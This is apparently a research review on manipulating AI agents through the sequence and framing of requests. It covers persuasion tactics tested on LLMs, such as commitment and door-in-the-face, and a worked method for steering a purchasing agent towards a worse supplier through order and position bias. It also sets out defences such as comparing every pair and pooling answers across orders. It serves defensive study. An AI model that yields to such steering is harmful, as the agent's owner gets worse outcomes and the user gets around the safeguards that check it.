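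Other models behave similarly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, compared with a gap of about 35 percentage points in people. It also cites research on eight other models that found weak or negligible effects. But Bose's scenarios described the earlier investment within a single prompt, so they did not test a choice the model had made itself.

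Models' training data describes these experiments, so they may copy the published results. Bose found a clear case of this with a famous test of conformity. The model gpt-oss-120B went along with a unanimous wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the prompt didn't name it. Copying can't explain the investment results, because a model copying the textbook finding would have escalated.

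Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other situations. When two copies of the model discussed the second investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures need checking because the paper gives the average share of money for one division as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size.

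In the other situation, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years, held stock options that depended on it, was going through a divorce, and was paying a child's college fees. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. It had made no earlier decision in the conversation, so this is an effect of the role and the story, not of an earlier request. Because of the stock options, funding the division could also have been a selfish choice rather than a mistaken one.

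Persistence in longer tasks varies between models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. People tend to stay with a goal longer than they should. Most of the models differed from people in their commitment to a goal, so human habits are a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

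On this evidence, a user can't count on a first order from D to make the assistant order from D again once D's record turns bad. But the model in the investment task got clear new figures showing that its choice had failed, while the assistant in the supplier example gets no new evidence that dropping A was a mistake.

### Starting with a small request

People who agree to a small request often become more willing to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, a caller asked Californian women a few questions about household soap. Three days later, the caller asked each woman to let five or six men spend two hours listing everything in her cupboards. Of the women surveyed, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

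The change may not come from the agreement itself. In a second experiment, 76% of residents who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny road-safety sign accepted a huge one in their front garden, compared with less than 20% of those who hadn't been asked. But Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that the 76% includes people who had turned down the tiny sign, and that the original article doesn't report how many did. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews several processes that an earlier request may set off, including a wish to be consistent and resentment at feeling pushed. These can work against each other, so an earlier request sometimes has no effect or makes people less willing to agree to the later one.

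Language models can respond strongly to an earlier agreement. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations with three models. On average, the principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%, a smaller effect than the same team had found in older models. Commitment, in which the model appears to have already agreed to something milder, had the strongest effect. It doubled the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse, from 32.7% to 65.8%. As with Armstrong's first answers, the researchers wrote the earlier agreement themselves.

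More generally, a gradual escalation of requests can weaken a model's refusals.

### Starting with a request that the agent refuses

The opposite approach, called the door-in-the-face technique, is to ask for too much, accept a refusal, and then ask for less. Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied it in 1975 by asking students to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. When this was the first request, 16.7% agreed, but 50% agreed if they had just refused to spend two years as regular volunteers at a detention centre. Cialdini proposed that the students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt obliged to make one in return.

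The finding has held up better than many from its period. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and got almost the same pattern, as Genschow recounts in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The usual effect is much smaller, though. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) combined the published experiments and found that the strategy had a correlation of 0.14 with agreeing to a request and 0.08 with carrying it out. If half the people in an experiment agreed overall, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% agreed after a refusal and 43% without one.

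Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether the technique works on nine commercial models. The experiment used 60 items, each of which asked for one critical opinion about a type of institution. Every conversation ended with the same small request, and only what came before it varied:

- **Cold request:** nothing came before it.
- **Harmless question:** the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic.
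- **Related refusal:** the model first received a much more extreme version of the same request, which it normally refused.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the model first received an extreme request on a different topic.

Jordan ran each item ten times in each condition, which makes 600 conversations per condition for every model. Two AI judges from other companies read each final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges agreed that the model had done what the user asked. The table shows the compliance rates for three of the four conditions:

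| Model | Cold request | After a harmless question | After a related refusal | Change from cold to related refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
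| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance, but the other seven are statistically significant. Opus 5's gain is slightly larger than the one in Cialdini's original experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar cold rate to Opus 5 on the same items, but its compliance fell to almost zero after a refusal.

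Jordan kept only items that Opus 5 refused at least once in an initial screening. This might have made the technique look more effective on Opus 5 than it was, because a model that refuses by chance in one round will tend to refuse less in the next. Jordan avoided the problem by measuring the cold rate again in the main experiment.

The least expected result was that the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Jordan does not have a firm explanation. The experiment did not test a harmless question on a different topic, which would have helped to show whether a change of subject matters.

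That result also shows why the cold request is the right comparison. Someone deciding whether to steer an agent with a sequence of requests could instead ask directly, and the cold rate measures how often that works. If the refusal were compared with the harmless question, which also puts one exchange before the small request, Haiku 4.5 would appear to gain 13.5 points from the refusal, rising from 0.3% to 13.8%. But a user who asked directly would have succeeded 29.8% of the time. Using the harmless question as the baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

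The unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, so a little under half of each model's gain came from having refused something extreme, whatever the topic. On five other models, it lowered compliance significantly. But the related refusal led to more compliance than the unrelated one on every model, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points. Making a concession therefore seems to increase compliance on every model, while the effect of having just refused varies between models.

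None of the 5,400 final replies that followed a related refusal mentioned a persuasion tactic. Jordan concludes that the models on which the technique backfired had not detected it, although a model could detect a tactic without mentioning it.

The gains did not extend beyond these opinion items. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that six of the models refused only some of the time. No model became significantly more likely to comply, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely. Most of those requests asked for usable material such as instructions or code. Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with the reasons for their earlier refusal. A model that has declined to make a sweeping judgement can offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but its objection to providing certain material also applies to a smaller amount of it. This explanation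 is based only on how the models behaved. Nothing in the data suggests that retreating from a large request gets around safety rules.

Suppose the employee with a cousin at supplier D tells the assistant to order from D regardless of what the other suppliers offer, and it refuses. The employee then asks for a small trial order. The earlier refusal would probably not make the assistant more likely to agree, and might make it less likely, because an order is an action with consequences and so is more like the requests in the test sets than like an opinion. The refusal could help if the employee only wanted the assistant to criticize D's competitors, and if the assistant ran on one of the four models that showed a gain.

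The employee could find out by trying both approaches. About 25 cold conversations and 25 with the refusal first would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as Opus 5's on a single question. Jordan collected all the conversations in August 2026, and the companies can update eight of the nine models without changing their names, so the answer might not stay true for long.

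## Comparing stepwise choices with choices from the full list

The central question is whether choosing in steps leads an agent to an outcome that it rejects when given the same options in one list. An experiment could present the options both ways, but nobody appears to have published one with an agent that answers one user's requests in a continuing conversation. The closest evidence comes from a small classifier and from tasks in which one option is correct.

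### Pairs and full lists on the same questions

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) tested Laya, a small neural network that reads a text, a question and a list of options, then gives each option a probability. In one task, Laya had to match an employee's message to one of 12 human-resources topics. The researchers asked it to choose from the full list and, separately, between the correct option and each wrong one. If the correct option wins all those pairs, it is a Condorcet winner, so a user who adds the options one at a time will reach it whatever their order.

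They tested the released model and a version that they had trained further on support tickets:

| Task and version | Options | Correct from the full list | Correct option wins every pair | Both methods right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, released | 12 | 73.9% | 74.8% | 84% |
| Support tickets, retrained | 12 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 94% |
| Human resources, released | 12 | 83.4% | 80.6% | 87% |
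| Human resources, retrained | 12 | 86.0% | 82.8% | 91% |
| Both lists merged, released | 24 | 67.6% | 65.4% | 78% |
| Both lists merged, retrained | 24 | 79.7% | 75.0% | 86% |

The two methods were about equally accurate, but they often failed on different questions. These figures imply that with 24 options, the released model picked the correct option from the full list on about 12% of questions even though that option lost at least one pair. A user could eliminate the correct option on these questions by starting with a pair it loses. On about 10% of questions, the correct option won every pair but the model rejected it from the full list, so choosing in steps would lead to a better answer.

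The order of the list may explain part of this disagreement, since shuffling it changed between 2% and 12% of the model's answers on the 12-option tasks. Laya is a classifier, not an agent, and another model wrote its test messages. The results show that the two procedures can lead one system to different choices, but not how often this would happen in a purchasing assistant.

Lin and colleagues compared choosing in stages with choosing from the full list, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In the staged version, the model picked one option from each of several small groups, then repeated this with the winners until one was left. With 160 options, staging raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points both on medical diagnosis and on finding the right document, so the two procedures gave different answers on at least about a fifth of the questions. In these tests, though, no agenda setter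 was trying to promote a wrong answer.

Splitting up a decision can also matter when there is no correct answer. *TPvG* (2026) tested models on a moral decision about how much money to keep. The models kept £6.03 more when they decided over a series of rounds than when they decided all at once. People showed the same broad pattern. Feedback about consequences also affected the models' choices, so the number of rounds may not account for the whole difference.

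### How a third option changes a choice between two others

The purchasing assistant prefers B to A whether or not C is on the list. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent lacks it, its choice from the full list depends partly on which losing options the list contains.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models that ranked three answers to the same prompt. They replaced one answer and checked whether the other two swapped places in the ranking. When the replaced answer was last in the list, the other two swapped in 7.1% of cases with the larger model and 10.5% with the smaller one. When it was first, they swapped in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. The researchers don't report how often the ranking changed when they repeated an identical list, so some of these reversals may be noise.

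Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the variation between repeated runs. They made 299,463 requests to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. For each item, they started with the right answer and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third option. Every kind of third option, even an unrelated one that received almost no probability, shifted the odds between the original two by more than this variation could explain.

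Shifts in the odds changed the top choice less often. On a set of banking questions, the top choice changed for 5% to 6% of items when the researchers added an ordinary third option, and for 15% when they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Among items where both original options had been serious contenders, it changed for 14% to 16% with the ordinary option and 31% with the paraphrase. These percentages include ordinary variation between runs and, for the paraphrase, cases where Jev chose the paraphrase itself.

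The paraphrase took probability mainly from the option it copied, which fell from about 34% to 24% on the contested items, while the right answer stayed at about 65%. This suggests that a user could also manipulate a full list, for example by listing a rival supplier twice under slightly different descriptions to weaken it.

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, adding an option that was clearly worse than another changed how strongly models preferred one of the original portfolios. It seldom changed which one they preferred unless they were nearly indifferent. A fair full list should therefore contain each available option exactly once, and testers should expect close choices to be the least stable.

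### What a favoured slot is worth over a sequence

Position bias can make stepwise and full-list choices differ even without a preference cycle. Suppose an agent choosing between two equally good suppliers picks the one in a favoured slot, such as second place in the question, 80% of the time. If the user saves their preferred supplier until last and puts it in that slot, it wins 80% of the time, however many equally good rivals came before it. The same supplier would win one time in three if the agent chose from a list of all three suppliers and the tester counterbalanced their order.

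Some of this gain comes from entering last, which would give the target a 50% chance even without position bias. The slot adds the other 30 percentage points. A user could also exploit position within a full list. If one place on the list carries four times the weight of any other, the target's chances are as follows:

| Equally good options | Full list, all orders averaged | Full list, target in the favoured place | Target enters last, no position bias | Target enters last in the favoured slot |
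|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 50% | 80% |

With three options, a user can get most of the benefit of using steps just by putting the target in the best place on the full list. The advantage of steps grows with the length of the list, because the target still has to beat only the one option left from the earlier steps.

When the options aren't equally good, the usual assumption is a logit model, in which each influence multiplies the odds. An 80–20 preference for the slot means odds of four to one, so

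odds that the target wins = 4 × (target's weight ÷ rival's weight)

If the agent would otherwise prefer a rival to the target four to one, the rival has four times the target's weight. The two factors cancel, so the agent chooses the target half the time.

A user can apply the bias at every step. Suppose the agent prefers one strong supplier four to one over each of two weaker ones, and the user wants one of the weaker two. The user first asks about the strong supplier and the other weak one, with the weak one in the favoured slot. Each has a 50% chance of surviving. The target then enters in the favoured slot, where it beats the strong supplier half the time and the weak one 80% of the time:

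(1/2 × 50%) + (1/2 × 80%) = 65%

Given the full list, the same model would choose the target about 20% of the time and the strong supplier about 59%, averaged over all list orders. Choosing in steps cuts the strong supplier's chance to 25%. An agent with a perfectly consistent ranking can therefore end up, most of the time, with an option it would usually reject from the full list.

A lean of 80% is large but plausible for close choices, since Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the second of two matched products about 74% of the time. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, found that an option's position could matter more than its content even when the options differed. Their agents, running on Qwen3.5 models, chose between emergency department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries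 unit. The choices depended largely on which option came first. The waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of new choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

The calculation assumes that the bias is the same at every step and that earlier answers don't affect later ones. In a continuing conversation, an agent might defend the supplier it has just chosen, which would make a target that enters last less likely to be chosen. It might also notice that the new question leaves out a supplier it had liked. The 65% is a prediction for separate conversations, and no experiment has yet tested it in a continuing one.

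### Whether the full list is the right standard

If an agent's choice from the full list is unreliable, a difference between it and a stepwise choice doesn't prove that anyone steered the agent. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) measured how often shuffling a list changes a model's answer in *Consider, Then Choose*. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from about 5% with two options to 17–19% with 20. GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, changed its answer on an average of 13.2% of questions across five sets of tasks, and on 27.7% of exam questions with ten options.

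A tester can correct for the effect of order by averaging over all possible orders, but this is practical only for short lists, because four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that judging many answers at once gives a model the most context, but amplifies position bias and makes it much harder to correct.

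Averaging doesn't help if the model can't handle a list that long. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose the correct diagnosis 98.5% of the time from five options, 77.5% from 160 and 49% from 640. The agent's choice from the full list is therefore a sensible standard when there are four suppliers, but with a catalogue of several hundred products it may be worse than a choice reached in stages.

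Das (2026) argues in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* that offering options in pairs is better even for short lists. The argument concerns human shoppers and starts with the probability p that a chooser pays proper attention to any one option. Choosing well from three options at once requires attention to all three, which has probability p³. Choosing in two steps requires attention to two options at each step, which has probability p⁴. Since p is less than 1, p⁴ is smaller than p³, so the full list gives a better chance of choosing well if p is the same in both cases.

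Das therefore assumes that people attend to each option better when they see only two. If p₂ is the probability of attending to an option in a pair and p₃ the probability in a list of three, pairs do at least as well when

p₂⁴ ≥ p₃³, or equivalently p₂ ≥ p₃^(3/4)

If p₃ is 0.70, p₂ has to reach about 0.765 (Das gives 0.761, a small error). That is a modest improvement, but the paper has no data showing that it happens. In its main example, a shopper picks the best of three drinks 60% of the time from the full list and 81% in steps. Both figures follow from attention rates Das chose for the illustration.

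If those rates were realistic, choosing in steps would protect the shopper from steering. At those rates, the shopper picks the second-best drink 40% of the time from the full list but at most 17% of the time in steps, even if the seller saves it until last. A seller who wanted to promote that drink would do better to show the full list.

For models, the evidence on this assumption is mixed. On the human-resources task, Laya chose correctly about 97.2% of the time between two options, compared with 83% to 86% from all 12. But a correct option that enters first has to win 11 times. If its chances in each pair were independent, it would win all 11 about 73% of the time. It actually did so on 81% to 83% of questions, because the losses were concentrated on the hard ones. That is still slightly below the full-list result.

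How the steps are arranged matters more as the list grows. With 160 options, an option that enters first in a single sequence of comparisons has to win 159 times, while a knockout bracket requires at most eight wins. If the best option enters first and wins each comparison 99% of the time, it survives the sequence about 20% of the time and the bracket about 92%. When Lin and colleagues prompted models to compare options in pairs, accuracy still fell as the list grew.

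Research on models as judges mostly compares judging answers in pairs with scoring each answer separately, so it adds little to the comparison with full lists. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used a knockout bracket to choose among eight solutions to the same problem. Several judges compared each pair in both orders, on different aspects such as logic or subject knowledge. The method did better than three alternatives in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, but none of those alternatives showed a judge all eight solutions together.

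*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) found a similar average benefit. Scores from a knockout had an average correlation of 0.475 with experts' scores, compared with 0.405 when a model scored each answer alone. But when the largest model tested judged translations, the knockout lowered the correlation from 0.397 to 0.268.

Comparing two answers directly helps when separate scores are too coarse to distinguish them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which a judge had given both answers the same score although one was better. When the judge had to compare the two directly, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

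The same sensitivity can become a weakness. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing their content. This reversed the judge's preference about 35% of the time when it compared answers in pairs, and 9% of the time when it scored them separately. When two answers were designed to be equally good, judges who scored them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Asking a model to compare two equal options therefore pushes it to find a difference, and a user can create one through wording or position.

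Supplier D is still a bad purchase, whichever procedure led to it. The standard matters most when no option is clearly best. In those cases, "the agent would reject it" can only mean that the agent seldom chooses that option when the tester presents the full list repeatedly in different orders.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use several sets of four suppliers. In one set, a single supplier would be best on every criterion, so testers would know the right answer. Another set would use the cyclic rankings from the supplier example. In a third, the suppliers would be almost equally good, since position bias should matter most when the options are close.

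For each set, the same agent would make its choice under three conditions, with 100 runs of every arrangement:

| Condition | What the agent sees | Arrangements | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | All four suppliers, in a fresh conversation | 24 orders | 2,400 |
| Cold pairs | Two suppliers, in a fresh conversation | 6 pairs in both orders | 1,200 |
| Continuing conversation | Three questions in a row, with each winner facing a newcomer | 96 sequences | 28,800 |

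The 96 sequences come from 12 orders of entry and eight ways of placing the suppliers within the three questions. For the cold condition, testers can calculate the outcome of every sequence from the 12 pair results instead of running each one, because a fresh conversation has no memory.

Comparing that calculation with the results of the continuing conversations would show how earlier exchanges affect the agent's choice. If the two match, the agent's pairwise preferences and position bias explain the outcome. If the target wins more often in the continuing conversations, the agent's earlier answers are helping the user. If it wins less often, the agent may be remembering the suppliers it dropped. To test whether seeing the full list undoes the effect of the steps, the tester could show the agent all four suppliers after the last question and ask whether it wants to keep its choice.

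Testers could also use the repeated runs to measure noise, by splitting the full-list runs in half at random and seeing how far the halves differ. They should pick the most successful of the 96 sequences using half the runs and measure its success rate on the other half. Using the same runs for both would inflate the rate. With 100 runs per sequence, the luckiest of 96 equally effective sequences would beat the true rate by about 12 percentage points.

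A final condition would test the user's main advantage, the ability to adapt. Testers would give a person or another model a target supplier and a limited number of questions, but no knowledge of the agent's preferences. They would compare the success rate with those of two simpler approaches, telling the agent to order from the target and leaving the best supplier off the list. If the agent refuses the instruction and looks up the missing supplier, but a series of questions still leads it to the target, the order of requests gives the user power they wouldn't otherwise have.

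The three main conditions require 32,400 requests for each set of suppliers. Rajput and colleagues made more than nine times as many for $6.79. An agent that reasons before answering would cost far more per request. To limit the cost, testers could run all 96 sequences for only a few sets and a random sample of the sequences for the rest.

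## Defences and what they cost

Each defence blocks some routes to a steered choice and leaves others open:

| Route | Defence | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | Compare every pair, then apply a tie-break fixed in advance | 12 questions for four options, 380 for 20 | Options nobody listed |
| Position bias | Ask in several orders and pool the answers | One request per order | Preference cycles |
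| Framing | Describe every option in the same neutral format, and state the priority | Someone has to choose the format and the priority | False facts |
| Missing options | Have the agent search for options itself | Search time | Options that are hard to find |
| Carry-over | Ask again in a fresh conversation | One request and a summary of the facts | Errors in the summary |
| A bad result that nobody questions | Show the alternatives the agent passed over | The reader's time | A reader who wants the bad result |

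### Comparing every pair

The user who led the purchasing assistant to supplier D relied on a comparison that nobody made, A against D. An agent, or the software that runs it, can close this gap by following a fixed procedure:

1. Collect every available option before choosing any of them. Add the options the agent can find for itself to those the user mentions, and list each one once.
2. Describe all the options in the same neutral format, with the same facts about each.
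3. Compare every pair in both orders, each time in a fresh conversation. An option beats another if it wins in both orders. If the two answers disagree, record a tie.
4. Find the top cycle. If it has only one member, choose that option and stop.
5. If it has several members, drop any option X for which another option beats X and also beats everything that X beats.
6. If more than one option is left, apply a tie-break that the agent's owner fixed beforehand, such as a weighted score, or ask the owner to choose.
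7. Keep the rejected options and the results. When a new option arrives, compare it with all of them, and then repeat steps 4 to 6.

The four suppliers make six pairs, so step 3 takes 12 questions. B beats A and D, A beats C and D, C beats B, and D beats C. All four suppliers are in the top cycle, so step 4 doesn't remove any of them. Step 5 removes D because A beats D and C, and C is the only supplier that D beats. A, B and C remain, and each beats one of the other two. If the owner has said that price settles a tie, the assistant orders from A. The user can't change this choice by asking in a different order, because no step depends on the order of the questions.

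Step 5 works for any agent that counts criteria as the assistant does. A supplier that is better than D on every criterion must also beat everything that D beats, so D always drops out. The step can't remove every option, because it only removes an option in favour of one with more wins, so the option with the most wins stays.

The tie-break must not depend on the order in which the user mentions the options, or the user could again control the outcome.

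The number of questions grows quickly with the length of the list:

| Method | 4 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence, one order per pair | 3 | 19 |
| One sequence, then check the survivor, both orders | At most 10 | At most 74 |
| Every pair, both orders | 12 | 380 |
| Every pair, both orders, five times each | 60 | 1,900 |

With the method in the second row, the agent can look for a Condorcet winner using fewer comparisons. A Condorcet winner survives any sequence, so the agent can run one sequence and then compare the survivor with each option it hasn't yet faced. If the survivor loses or ties, there is no Condorcet winner, and the agent needs the full procedure. In the supplier example, D survives, and asking "A or D?" is enough to show that there is no Condorcet winner.

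Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) show in *LLM-RankFusion* how badly a ranking can go wrong when it is based on an incomplete set of comparisons. They had models rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query, using two standard sorting methods, bubble sort and heapsort. Bubble sort carries the current winner along the list one comparison at a time, much like an amendment vote, and repeats this until the list is in order. Heapsort arranges the passages in a tree, so a good passage needs fewer wins to reach the top.

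When the researchers started from an order designed to be hard for bubble sort, GPT-4's score for ranking quality fell from 72.0 to 39.6 out of 100. With heapsort, the same order lowered the score only from 73.5 to 72.7. Zeng and colleagues recommend combining the rankings from several sorting methods or several models, so that a single unfavourable order has less influence.

Their results also show that step 3 will produce many ties. When they compared all pairs in both orders and recorded disagreements as ties, GPT-4 produced an average of 79 true cycles among 161,700 triples. Another 4,450 triples were inconsistent because of ties, for example when X tied with Y and Y tied with Z, but Z beat X. Two options that tie in step 3 may therefore not be equally good, so repeating the comparison is often worthwhile.

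The case for the full procedure is mathematical. Nobody appears to have tested it against a user who is trying to steer an agent.

### Saving comparisons with BlitzRank

An agent can ask fewer questions if it ranks several options at a time and reuses what each ranking implies. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) starts with the puzzle of finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at once. Each race puts all five horses in order, though a knockout would use only the winner. The results can also be combined. If horse 1 beats horse 2 and horse 2 beats horse 3, horse 1 doesn't need to race horse 3. Seven races are enough if all this information is used.

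BlitzRank applies the same reasoning to a model's rankings. It records every pairwise result that a ranking reveals, adds the results that follow by transitivity, and stops when it knows how the leading options relate to all the others. To find the best of n options by ranking k at a time, it needs at most

(n − 1) ÷ (k − 1) requests, rounded up

if the model's preferences are transitive. With 20 options in groups of five, that is five requests. If the preferences contain cycles, the proven limit is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, or 190 requests, though the method usually stops much sooner.

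The researchers tested BlitzRank on 14 sets of search queries, with 100 documents per query. With groups of ten, it used about 42,000 tokens per query on average across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, while a method that compared documents in pairs used 324,000. Their quality scores were almost the same, at 56.9 and 57.0 out of 100.

If the model's answers form a cycle, BlitzRank treats the options in it as tied. The keyword scores of tied documents had a spread about 40% smaller than those of neighbouring groups of the same size. This suggests most cycles involved documents that were hard to tell apart. Groups of 20 produced more cycles than groups of ten, possibly because models neglect the middle of a long list.

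Treating a cycle as a tie is reasonable for search results but doesn't protect the purchasing assistant. All four suppliers belong to one cycle, so any of them, including D, is a correct answer under BlitzRank's guarantee.

Relying on transitivity also lets a user who controls the questions steer the choice. Suppose the assistant has preferred B to A, C to B, and D to C. BlitzRank's stopping rule would infer that D beats A and accept D without comparing the two directly. The schedule the researchers used would avoid this, because with four options in pairs it runs a knockout bracket, which only A or B can win. An agent that uses BlitzRank should therefore choose the groups itself and compare the winner directly with every other option before committing.

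The method also assumes that the model always gives the same answer about a given pair. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong answer could in principle turn a long, correct ranking into one large tie, although they saw little sign of this with capable models.

### Keeping rejected options available

When a user insists on discussing quotes one at a time, the agent can keep a list of the options it has turned down and refuse any new option that is worse than one of them on every criterion. This is a simple version of the memory-based rules that Thornley and Petersen proposed for agents with incomplete preferences.

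With the order A, B, C, D, the assistant still moves from A to B and then to C. But it refuses D because it has already turned down A, so it ends up with C. No order leads to D as long as the user mentions A. If A comes before D, the rule blocks D, and if D comes first, A replaces it. The order still decides which of A, B and C the assistant chooses.

The exact wording of the rule matters. Suppose the assistant instead refused any supplier that would lose a direct comparison with one it had turned down. In the order C, D, B, A, it would choose D over C. It would then refuse B because C beats B, and refuse A because B beats A. It would end up buying from D, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

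The assistant has to compare each new supplier with every supplier already on its list, so four suppliers take at most six comparisons. It also has to store the list where the user can't reset it, so that the list persists when the user opens a new conversation.

### Pooling answers from different orders

Comparing each pair in both orders is the simplest way to pool answers. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested a more thorough version. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as groups of countries, and asked whether the second or third was more similar to the first. They wrote 32 versions of each question, covering every combination of two orders, two kinds of label, two ways of assigning the labels, two framings, and asking or not asking for an explanation.

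GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The most natural way to ask was also the most biased, and with it GPT-4 chose the first option almost 92% of the time. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that the models chose the first option 64.29% of the time in a simpler experiment with 64,800 trials. After the researchers pooled the answers from randomised prompts, the rate was 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama.

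This result follows largely from the design. If each item appears equally often in each position, the pooled answers can't favour a position, whatever the model does. The 50% figure therefore shows that pooling removes the effect of position, but it doesn't show that the pooled answers are right.

Khan, L and Misri also measured accuracy in *Bits or permutations?* (2026). They gave two very small models 1,200 four-option questions and averaged the answers over four orders, so that each option appeared once in each position. Accuracy rose from 49% to 55% for the smaller model and from 67% to 71% for the larger one.

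Averaging over four orders reduced the sensitivity to order but did not remove it. When the researchers reversed all four orders, the chosen option changed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. One likely reason for the remaining sensitivity is that rotating a list changes each option's place but keeps most of its neighbours the same. Using four orders also costs four times as much as using one.

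Pooling results from both orders removes position bias because the bias favours X in one order and Y in the other. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when X comes second. The average is 60%, which still reflects the model's preference for X, but the 10 points X gains by coming first cancel the 10 it loses by coming second.

Pooling answers from both orders doesn't remove a preference cycle, because the assistant's preference within each pair is the same in either order. Pooling can even make a cycle easier to exploit. Suppose an assistant with such a cycle has no position bias and picks the supplier it prefers in each pair only 60% of the time. If the user asks about A and B, then adds C and then D, an assistant that answers once at each step ends up choosing D about 50% of the time. If it instead takes the majority of 101 answers at each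 step, it picks the preferred supplier in each pair about 98% of the time and ends up choosing D about 94% of the time. A company that pools answers should therefore also compare all the pairs.

### Telling the agent what to ignore or what to value

Instructions are the cheapest defence, but telling a model to ignore position does little. The researchers behind *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tried this in ACES. One prompt told the agents not to let a product's position influence them. Another added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a purchase were when a product was in the top row instead of the bottom row:

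| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about position | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position; the user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The paper reports no statistically significant change in Claude Sonnet 4's position effects after the first instruction, but the published standard errors suggest that the model's top-row advantage did fall, though most of it remained. Brucks and Toubia similarly found that telling models that the order and labels were randomised weakened neither bias.

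Mentioning the user's interest in price had a much larger effect. It increased the boost to a product's odds from a 10% price cut from about 18% to 23%, depending on the model, to 81% to 165%. The large advantage of an "Overall Pick" badge also disappeared for two of the models and shrank sharply for the third.

Telling an agent to ignore position gives it no new basis for choosing, so options that were nearly tied stay nearly tied. Giving the agent a priority separates the options, so position has less effect on its choice, as in *The Default Trap*.

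Showing a model an example can increase its bias towards one position. Zeng and colleagues gave models a worked comparison in both orders to show that swapping two passages shouldn't change the answer. By their measure, this reduced the bias in six of nine models, but GPT-4 went from a 9-point bias towards the second passage to an 81-point bias towards the first.

For the purchasing assistant, the owner could specify how to score price, speed and quality, and how much each counts. A single weighted score would also remove the cycle. The owner needs to set the weights, because otherwise the employee with a cousin at D could choose weights that favour D over whichever supplier is left.

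### Training for consistent answers

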